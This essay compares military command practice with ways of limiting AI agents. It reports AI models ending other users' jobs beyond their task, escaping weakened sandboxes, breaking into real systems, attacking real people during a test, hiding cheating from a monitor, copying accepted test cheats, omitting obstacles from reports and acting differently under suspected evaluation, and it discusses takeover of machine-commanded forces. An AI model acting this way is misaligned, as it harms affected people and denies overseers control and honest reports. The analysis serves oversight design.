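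The directive's limits on time and place are more concrete, and they amount to bounded autonomy rather than mission command. A weapon must complete an engagement within the period and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing.

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to approve most new systems before formal development and again before use in the field. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms or mission can require a new review. But human-supervised systems are exempt from these reviews if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. The exemption is reasonable, since nobody could approve each shot in a barrage, but it may cover a missile defence system like the Patriot. Exempt systems still need testing and a legal review.

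The directive also doesn't cover cyber capabilities or unarmed vehicles, so it wouldn't apply to the cyber agents that Nichols wants officers to command or the vehicle that carried the wounded soldier in Hepworth and colleagues' story.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

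A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defence secretary that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions and otherwise modest changes. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

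The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A supplier with that power could leave soldiers without a system they need in the middle of a battle. But if the supplier can't stop the system, one fewer organisation can halt a model that has gone wrong, and the supplier may understand the model best.

### Reserved decisions

Commanders keep some decisions for themselves, usually because the stakes are high or the decision affects much more than one unit. This works best for decisions that are rare and can wait.

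On 12 March 1994 Bosnian Serb artillery fired on French peacekeepers near Bihac in Bosnia. Two NATO aircraft arrived within minutes of the request for help, but only the UN Secretary-General's special representative could authorise an attack. He spent several hours looking for a political solution before agreeing around midnight. The mission was then cancelled because of bad weather, communication problems and difficulty finding the guns again. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) reports that many French soldiers were injured in the meantime, and it treats the case as a warning against keeping authority at too high a level.

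The UN had reason to reserve the decision, since an air strike could have drawn its troops further into the war. But the aircraft were useful only if someone could decide quickly. The special representative could have authorized attacks in advance under specified conditions and decided only the other cases himself.

Similarly, an AI agent can carry on with ordinary work but refer certain decisions to a person. If the engineer reserves the decision to switch the live website to the new copy, she should be available when the copy is ready, or tell the agent what to do until she is. She also needs enough evidence to judge for herself whether to switch, such as a separate program's comparison of the old and new records.

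### Command by negation

The U.S. Navy often uses command by negation because a fleet may face threats from the air, other ships and submarines at the same time. The officer in charge of air defence might announce that he is sending two fighters to look at an unknown aircraft. He sends them at once, and the admiral intervenes only if she objects.

Under command by negation, a subordinate may act unless a superior objects. If the radio fails, the unit keeps going and nobody can stop it, whereas a unit that needs approval stops.

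The superior also has to understand what is happening in time to intervene. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter. The captain told his superior that he would fire if the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, and asked him to agree. The superior agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. A few minutes later, the ship shot it down and killed all 290 people on board. The captain had asked for agreement, so this was not pure command by negation. But a superior with only a veto would have relied on the same mistaken report and had the same few minutes to question it.

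Under command by negation, an AI agent announces what it is doing while a person or another program watches and can order it to stop. Deleting a database may take a second, so a person who reads the log every half hour has no real veto. One remedy is to make the agent wait half an hour before any deletion and let it carry on with ordinary steps in the meantime. The supervisor then has time to object to the few steps she couldn't reverse.

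### Nuclear weapons and the intolerable error

Commanders accept that most limits will sometimes fail, but not the limits on nuclear weapons, where a single unauthorised launch could kill millions of people. Yet a weapon that might not work when the president orders its use is a poor deterrent. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. The weapons should always work on a proper order and never without one, but measures that help meet one demand tend to make the other harder to meet.

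Suppose a weapon has three safeguards, all of which have to open before it can explode. Each opens on 99% of proper orders and on one in 1,000 improper attempts. If they fail independently, the weapon works on 97% of proper orders and on one in a billion improper attempts. Adding a fourth such safeguard lowers the risk to one in a trillion, but the weapon then works on only 96% of proper orders.

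American standards from 1968 set the acceptable risk of an accidental nuclear explosion at one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a fire or plane crash. Nobody can confirm probabilities this low by observation, so engineers have to derive them from the design by multiplying the failure probabilities of the separate safeguards. This works only if the safeguards don't share a weakness, such as a single stolen code that opens every lock.

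In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies. Soldiers can guard, move and maintain a locked weapon, but they can't use it without a code from higher command. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The lock works whether a soldier is disloyal, mistaken or acting on a forged order.

Military officers worried that launch codes might not arrive in time. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they could not delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. If Blair was right, the people responsible for making sure the missiles could launch when ordered had quietly removed a protection that others relied on to prevent unauthorized launches.

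A government can also delegate authority in advance. President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions if an attack came and they could not reach him. Prime ministers write letters to the commanders of Britain's missile submarines, who open them only if an attack appears to have destroyed the government. Both arrangements reduce what an enemy could gain by killing the country's leaders first.

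A nuclear power wants its enemy to know that cutting off the leader will not prevent retaliation, so that the enemy has less reason to try. But the fictional vehicle that took a detour when its message didn't get through gives an enemy a reason to jam the link, because it gains freedom when it loses contact. When they lose contact, most AI agents should therefore keep the same limits or stop.

Engineers can usually put strong locks on an agent's actions, because the "always" half of the dilemma, the need for the agent to act whenever it should, matters much less in ordinary work. If a lock on deletion stops an agent from removing old backups, the company pays a little more for storage. The full dilemma applies when failing to act would also be a disaster, for example when an agent has to shut off part of a hospital's network within seconds to stop an attack.

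### The equivalents for AI agents

| Military limit | Equivalent for an AI agent | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary or phase line | A sandbox, which isolates the agent from other files and networks | The sandbox has a gap, or something the task needs is outside |
| Rules of engagement; "tight" and "free" | A list of allowed or forbidden actions | The list doesn't cover the situation |
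| Ration of fuel or ammunition | A cap on money or computing | A cheap action does great harm |
| Reserved decision | Referral upward | Nobody is available, or nobody can judge the proposal |
| Command by negation; an order to cease fire | Announced actions and a stop command | The order comes too late |
| Coded lock | A permission or key that the agent doesn't have | Someone leaves the key within reach |

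Reversible actions have no good military equivalent, because nobody can take back a missile after firing it. An AI agent can work on a copy, write a draft without sending it or release a change to 1% of customers first. If something goes wrong, its principal can restore the earlier version. Restoring it doesn't help with a leaked password or an email that someone has already read. The principal also has to notice the mistake while the earlier version still exists. A month of backups would not have gone back far enough to restore the corrupted customer records in the cloud-bill example.

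### An agent with too much access

A case at Anthropic shows how much an agent's permissions can matter. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026), a researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. The model ended all similar evaluations on the system, including those of other users, even though the researcher had specifically warned it to be careful about this.

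The task required permission to end one job, but the agent could end everyone's. A warning works only if the agent is careful, and this agent was not. An account that could end only that researcher's jobs would have protected the other users, and permission to end only the one job would have protected the researcher's other jobs too. Neither limit would have slowed the task, though someone would have had to set up the account.

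### How well sandboxes hold

A sandbox limits an agent only if the sandbox has no gaps, and software often has them. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested what Anthropic's models do when they find a gap. They gave the models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help finish the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Once outside, they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did.

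*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers test results that Anthropic reported in November 2026. In a weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

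O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried three remedies: describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, using the automated check that Anthropic offers in Claude Code, and giving the model tools for viewing and reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. Simple measures like these cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A cut that large would lower a rate of one in three to about 1.3%. Clear rules evidently help even when the sandbox has a weakness, so some of the models' behaviour may have come from not knowing what was allowed.

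Models have also reached real systems during tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. After a wider search, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) put the number of such incidents at four. In all four, Claude was told during an outside partner's test that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the system was misconfigured and had access.

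In another case, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

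These cases don't show how often agents break limits in ordinary work, because the models were assigned to hack and ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four, although in most of them the model probably had no comparable opportunity. For a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported incidents in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and in all of them the model was trying to complete the user's task. An outside partner also saw Mythos 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, which Anthropic rated low in severity.

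OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives models difficult or impossible tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without the safeguards of the finished product, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised goal in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a smaller improvement on more ordinary work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A new model can therefore pass a test modelled on a known incident and still be flagged for serious misbehaviour in other work.

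### Failing a task instead of breaking a rule

Many of these incidents began with a task that the agent couldn't finish within its limits. According to Air Force doctrine, human subordinates with too little authority for a task may also feel driven to exceed that authority, while too much authority can lead to chaotic, uncoordinated operations. A principal who tightens an agent's limits should therefore check that the task is still possible, or make it acceptable for the agent to fail.

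Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the job. A model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether models will follow it.

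The rule conflicts with the disciplined initiative the Army expects. Under Microsoft's draft, the vehicle facing the fallen tree should probably have waited, because its orders set a 5% limit on deviations it could make without reporting back. A company selling AI agents to millions of customers has good reason to accept some such failures. It can't know every customer's purpose well enough to decide when breaking a rule would serve that purpose, and every copy of the model would share any mistaken habit. But an army that trained its officers to fail whenever the rules didn't fit would lose much of what mission command offers.

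A failed task is safe only if the agent reports it. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI found that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If an agent copying a database stays within its limits but skips the records it can't open and doesn't report them, an engineer may switch off the old database, believing the copy is complete.

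OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its programming agent. The engineer can similarly ask the agent to list everything it couldn't do. She should also compare the number of records in the two databases, because omissions the agent doesn't report will still show up in the totals.

### Ranking the limits

No experiment has compared all these limits on the same agents and tasks, so the ranking below is a judgment based on how each limit works and how it has failed. It applies to an agent doing ordinary office or programming work.

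| Limit | Harm prevented (1 = most) | Performance lost (1 = least) | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions and a sandbox | 1 | 4 | No gaps, and access to everything the task needs |
| A few reserved decisions | 2 | 6 | A person who is available and can judge |
| Reversible actions | 3 | 3 | Someone notices the mistake in time |
| Written rules | 4 | 5 | The agent understands and follows them |
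| Spending cap | 5 | 1 | The harm would cost money to cause |
| Announced actions with a stop command | 6 | 2 | Someone is watching and can act fast enough |
| Approval of every action | 7 | 7 | A reviewer who stays careful |

Narrow permissions rank first because they work without the agent's agreement or anyone's attention. They would rank below reserved decisions if the agent were good at finding gaps, as the models in the hacking tests were. A stop command ranks low because most harmful computer actions finish within seconds, but it would rank much higher for a slow vehicle or an agent that has to wait before deleting anything.

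The value of a limit also depends on which other limits are already in place. Suppose an agent causes a $50,000 disaster once in every 1,000 tasks, an average of $50 a task. Each task involves 20 permission requests, and a supervisor who earns $60 an hour spends five seconds on each, so her time costs $1.67 per task. If she catches 13.6% of the dangerous requests, as the testers in Anthropic's trial did, her reviews prevent $6.80 of harm per task, which is more than her time costs.

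Now suppose she first gives the agent an account with fewer permissions, which prevents 90% of the disasters. Only $5 of expected harm per task remains, and her approvals prevent 68 cents of it, less than half of what her time costs. Over 1,000 tasks, she would spend about 28 hours on approvals. She would do better to spend part of that time checking that the account can't delete anything.

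## What soldiers bring to delegation that AI agents lack

Narrow permissions can stop an agent from deleting a database, but they don't help it choose well among the actions it is still allowed to take. An army relies on the officer to choose well. Under the U.S. Army manual, mission command requires competent subordinates who share a common approach to operations and have learned to make their own decisions. Commanders and subordinates also have to trust each other, and officers answer personally for what they do. Tests can establish whether an AI agent is competent at a given task, but the other conditions are harder for an agent to meet.

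### Trust and the unobserved agent

In April 2003 David Perkins's armoured brigade drove into the centre of Baghdad in raids known as "thunder runs". Perkins credits their success to senior commanders who stated a clear intent, trusted their subordinates' judgment and took responsibility for the risks those subordinates ran. They had grounds for that trust, because an American brigade commander has usually served for about 20 years under a long series of superiors who evaluated him.

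An officer's record predicts his conduct only if he behaves the same way when nobody is watching. Officers don't always do so, and they often have barracks cleaned up just before an inspection. But the people who serve with an officer also see him exhausted, frightened and off duty, and few people can keep up an act under those conditions for 20 years.

An AI agent doesn't get tired of keeping up an act, and it may be able to tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Alignment evaluations test whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

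The 96% doesn't show that the model behaves worse in real use. The model may also suspect a test during ordinary work, and if it behaved well whether or not it suspected one, it would be as trustworthy as an honest officer. The important question is how much the suspicion changes its behavior. In Anthropic's audits, awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

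Some evidence from older models suggests that tests can make them look better behaved than they are. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during a UK AISI test. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In replicas of the test, it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So its stated belief that the targets were simulated may not have been the reason it attacked.

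Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that her agent misbehaves whenever it doesn't suspect a test. If such an agent would suspect half of her tests, four tests without misbehaviour reduce that chance to below 1%. If it would suspect 96% of them, she needs 59. If it would suspect them all, the chance stays at 10% however many tests she runs.

She could watch the agent's reasoning during real work instead, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. UK AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

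Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals other than the intended ones, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

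Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. Their judgment gives little reassurance about later models. As rulers who kept their armies weak understood, a principal who is safe only because her agent is weak loses that safety as the agent improves.

### Uneven abilities

A good record also misleads if the agent's abilities are uneven. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a 30-hour robotics task, but that record would not have predicted its failures on a ten-second task.

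Even occasional mistakes matter in work with many steps. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete a 20-step task correctly only 54% of the time.

Nichols wants to qualify agents task by task because their abilities are so uneven. In METR's tests, Mythos Preview wrote exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) that would have taken a well-paid expert a working day, but it failed a code-breaking challenge that no other tested model has solved either. Nichols would let commanders use existing tests, such as Cybench for offensive cyber operations, or build their own. The results would count toward a unit's readiness rating.

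Qualifying an agent for a task can take hundreds of attempts. Mythos Preview's six robotics successes show, with 95% confidence, only that its success rate is at least about 61%. An agent would have to succeed about 300 times in a row to show a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence.

Even 300 successes are evidence only about conditions like those in the test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that agents undermine the assumptions that connect test results to behaviour in the field. For example, an agent chooses its own sources and tools, so it may face situations that testers never tried.

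Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims, for instance that an agent stays within a defined mission whose limits the software enforces. They also recommend specifying the conditions under which test evidence expires. Armies do something similar with pilots, who lose their qualification if they don't fly often enough.

### Common training

At Sedan, Kirchner pushed forward without orders because he knew what Guderian wanted from armoured units. Officers learn to predict one another by attending the same schools, using the same terms and correcting misunderstandings in exercises.

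An AI agent may know the manuals better than any officer, but it has not been through those exercises with its commander. She can let it keep a memory of earlier work so that it gets to know her, including what she means by "the usual format" and how much risk she accepts before a deadline. But Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with a growing memory is no longer quite the agent that was tested, even if nobody has announced a change. Its test results therefore go out of date as its memory grows.

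Developers also replace their models every few months. Mythos 5.2 reached outside a weakened sandbox far less often than Mythos 5. That was an improvement, but a commander who had learned how Mythos 5 behaved would have had to learn how the new model behaved. An army would have the same problem if it replaced all its battalion commanders at once.

Some of the training could go to the people who command the agents. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that armed forces should focus less on the reliability of the model alone and more on how well people and machines think together. On that view, the exercises that matter are those in which a commander and her agents work through surprises together.

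### What punishment and careers do

In 2017 two American destroyers, the *Fitzgerald* and the *John S. McCain*, collided with merchant ships in separate accidents, and 17 sailors died. The Navy dismissed both captains and the admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet, who was on neither ship.

The prospect of dismissal gives other captains a reason to be careful and other admirals a reason to check that crews have had enough training. It also makes delegation safer. An officer who has worked 20 years towards a command can lose it for one serious act of misconduct, so a superior who can't watch him still knows he has a strong reason to behave.

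An AI agent has no career at stake. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, which may produce a better agent, but this prospect deters the current agent only if it acts to avoid being retrained or withdrawn. Such an agent might hide its misconduct instead of stopping it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models in training when a monitor detected cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

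Responsibility therefore has to stay with people. International law holds a commander responsible for her troops' war crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to do what she could to prevent or punish them. The soldier who committed the crime is guilty too. If an AI agent did the killing, there is no such soldier, and only the commander and the people who built, tested and approved the agent can be held responsible.

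A commander who will have to answer for what an AI agent does has a reason to test it, limit it or leave it behind. She would lose that reason if she could blame the agent afterwards. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow objected that it is unfair to hold a commander responsible for a machine whose actions she can't predict or control, but she knows this about the machine before she uses it. His objection is much stronger if her superiors order her to use an agent she has had no chance to test.

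She also can't answer for choices she doesn't know about. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn that the design of an AI system can contain political and ethical choices that its users never see. For example, someone may have decided how much evidence the system needs before it marks a truck as hostile. Whoever made or approved that decision should answer for it. A record of the data behind each recommendation would help an inquiry find such choices. But INSS's *The Agentic Database and Military Command* describes such records as necessary but not sufficient for military accountability.

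Armies also often fail to hold people accountable. In March 1968 American soldiers murdered several hundred villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. The Army charged 26 men, but courts-martial convicted only Lieutenant William Calley, who spent about three and a half years under house arrest. The threat of punishment makes officers more careful on average, but it doesn't guarantee how any one of them will behave.

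### The soldier who refuses

At My Lai, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and a group of villagers and had the villagers flown to safety. In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup, and the coup soon collapsed.

The best-known case of independent judgment is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people imagine someone like Petrov when they ask for a human in the loop. Petrov knew that the system was new and untested. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that he had only one alarm to weigh and time to doubt it, whereas a modern AI system might have shown him dozens of high-confidence alerts at once.

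*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) explains why an army as a whole needs people like this. An order to take an island passes through many officers, who turn it into smaller orders for ships, landing craft and guns. They should nearly always obey, or the army couldn't function. But if the order comes from a traitor or a forger, each of them can question, delay or refuse it, so the corruption doesn't automatically spread to everyone below.

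Obedient machines remove this check. Air forces are developing "loyal wingman" drones, several of which follow one piloted aircraft and replace pilots who could have refused orders. Later, a person may give orders only to another machine, which then directs the drones. If armies keep replacing people this way to the top of the chain of command, a single hacker, plotter or misaligned system could take over a decisive share of the force.

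Suppose a plotter needs ten battalion commanders, and each has an independent 50% chance of joining him. The chance that all ten join is about one in 1,000. If obedient machines command the battalions instead, he needs nobody's agreement. Real officers' decisions aren't independent, because they watch what their colleagues do, so the real risk is higher than one in 1,000. But the plotter still has to win over more people than he would with machines.

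Torges takes three safeguards from the command of nuclear weapons. "Integrity of command" means that the force acts only on genuine orders, which requires cryptographic authentication and well-protected communications. "Containment" limits how much of the force any one person or machine can reach and avoids weaknesses that all parts share, so that a hacker who captures one swarm of drones can't also take over the others. "Soundness of command" checks the orders themselves, either by requiring several people to agree before the force acts or by having machines lower in the chain of command reject orders that fail a narrow test, such as whether they are legal.

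Torges expects commanders to accept the integrity and containment measures because these protect their control. Commanders often resist soundness measures, which restrain them and usually need their consent. But authentication can't stop a rightful commander's orders for a coup, because those orders are genuine.

The main objection to letting machines refuse orders is that it weakens the human control it is supposed to protect. A misaligned agent could disobey an order by falsely claiming that it was illegal. An enemy could provoke refusals by making a barracks look like a hospital. The agent's idea of what is legal would also come partly from the company that trained it, which nobody elected. American policy leans towards obedience. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), the White House asked in a June 2026 memorandum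 for military AI that is steerable and controllable and respects the chain of command.

Wrong refusals would also be common. If one order in 10,000 is plainly unlawful, and an agent refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones, it will wrongly refuse about 100 orders for each one it rightly refuses. Soldiers waiting for artillery support could not accept that many wrong refusals, but they would be tolerable for orders that are rare and can wait, such as sending armed units into the capital.

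Refusal also takes less control away from people if the agent may only decline to act, must report its refusal to a second authority and must always accept shutdown. Thompson went further than refusal when he told his crew to fire on the American soldiers if they attacked the villagers he was rescuing. Few people would want to give a machine that permission.

For large uses of force, requiring several people to agree is a better first safeguard than relying on AI agents to refuse, because it doesn't depend on the agents' judgment. That judgment is still unreliable. Mythos 5, for example, attacked targets it had described as real people. But plotters can replace or intimidate a few officials, so it may still be worth letting AI agents lower in the chain of command refuse a narrow set of orders.

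### Cheating that spreads

Torges is concerned about machines that follow orders too faithfully, but AI agents can also follow one another's example and break orders. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade cheating, but an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that just returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

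In many of the experiments, the agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions, with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one. The table combines results from several experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from others (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and nearly always rejected | 34% |
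| A cheat that the system accepted and an audit later reversed | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

Agents seem to treat whatever the system accepts as permitted. Even without a cheat to copy, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. But a rejected cheat also spread, probably because it still showed the agents a way to pass. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, so catching a cheat is not enough to stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it.

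Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. None of the work was labelled as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating stayed at 12%.

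In a smaller experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 teammates to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, after which 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Many soldiers would respond less well to a bad example. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

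Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, put an approved cheat into a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the cheat, which fits Vaid's result for Claude. But it never removed the cheat either, so the cheat would have remained in the project, where a more easily influenced agent could find it.

Agents copy accepted misconduct, as people do. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the percentages don't predict how often this happens in companies. But the experiments do show that an agent's record of working alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team, which is a problem for anyone who qualifies agents one at a time.

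### Mistakes that all copies share

Copies of one model often fail on the same cases, even when they don't see each other's work, because they have had the same training. Suppose three reviewers each misjudge 10% of plans, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three always misjudge the same plans, it is wrong 10% of the time. If half of each reviewer's mistakes are shared by all three and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong nearly 6% of the time, and adding more copies can't reduce this below 5%.

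*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence? (2026)* recommends that auditors not treat an AI agent as independent if it runs on the same model as the agent it checks. Testers from the same model family have the blind spots they are supposed to find. An ordinary program that counts the records in two databases doesn't share those blind spots.

In war, the enemy looks for such blind spots. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear that commanders who all rely on similar AI systems will lose the variety of judgment that helps an army notice deception. A trick that fools one copy of a model may well fool every copy in the army, whereas it might not work on a second officer after fooling the first.

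### What a principal can do with an agent but not with an officer

Identical copies are also an advantage, because what a principal learns about one applies to the rest if they have the same instructions, tools and memory. A company can run the 300 trials of a qualification overnight, whereas an army can't have an officer cross the same river 300 times. The company can also restore the agent to an earlier moment and change a single fact. Vaid did this by showing agents the same cheat under different labels, and found that the label made a difference.

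Inquiries into misconduct can use the same method. An officer explains his decision afterwards, from memory and with his career at stake, and nobody can put him back into the situation. Järviniemi and colleagues, by contrast, could repeatedly place Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the incident. They found similar problems in other developers' models. They also advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

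Agents leave far more complete records than officers do, and no army could search everything its officers had written and done. When Anthropic searched its transcripts for more incidents like its models' break-ins, a first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. But Anthropic had missed one of the four incidents in an earlier, narrower search because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which models had internet access. Claude may also share blind spots with the Claude models whose transcripts it checks.

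Researchers can also look for signs of an agent's motives inside the model. Vaid trained a detector on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to recognise when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, agents that had seen a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that had seen the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. Methods like this may eventually show whether an agent behaves well only because it suspects a test, but they are still too imprecise to replace the years an officer's colleagues spend getting to know him.

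A principal can also limit the spread of bad habits by switching to a new agent. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The engineer could therefore start each job with a new agent and give it only the notes it needs, although it would then lack whatever else the old one had learned about her wishes.

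Retraining can correct a fault in every copy of a model at once, whereas an army may need years to change how its officers think. But the model may learn to handle only the incidents it was trained on, so the developer has to keep some incidents out of training and test whether the correction works on those too.

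## Agents more capable than their commanders

A developer who retrains a model still needs someone who can tell whether its new behaviour is right. Armies usually have such a person, because most commanders once did their subordinates' jobs. A brigade commander who has led a battalion can notice when a battalion's plan puts a river crossing in the wrong place, and can judge afterwards whether the battalion's commander was careless or unlucky. The commander of a superhuman agent could not have written the agent's plan and may not be able to tell a good plan from a bad one.

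The closest human parallel is an elected leader who directs generals. Abraham Lincoln had served for about a month in an Indian campaign and had seen no combat, yet he chose and dismissed the generals who fought the Civil War under him. Political scientists disagree about how an amateur can control such experts.

### Civilians in charge of generals

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington proposed a bargain he called objective control. Civilians decide when and why to use force, and generals decide how. The generals obey and stay out of politics in return for autonomy in their own field. Huntington thought this would keep an army both loyal and good at fighting. His bargain resembles mission command at the highest level, except that the civilians who state the intent have never done the generals' job.

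In *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), Risa Brooks argues that the bargain gives civilians authority but weakens their control. A president can't choose a sensible goal without knowing how many troops and how much time and risk it would require, and he depends on the generals to tell him. When Barack Obama reviewed the war in Afghanistan in 2009, senior officers pressed for a large counterinsurgency campaign, played down the political obstacles and showed little interest in other options. General Stanley McChrystal later said that, as a "technician", he had needed the extra troops to achieve his objectives. He may have been right, but Obama also needed to know whether a smaller objective would be enough.

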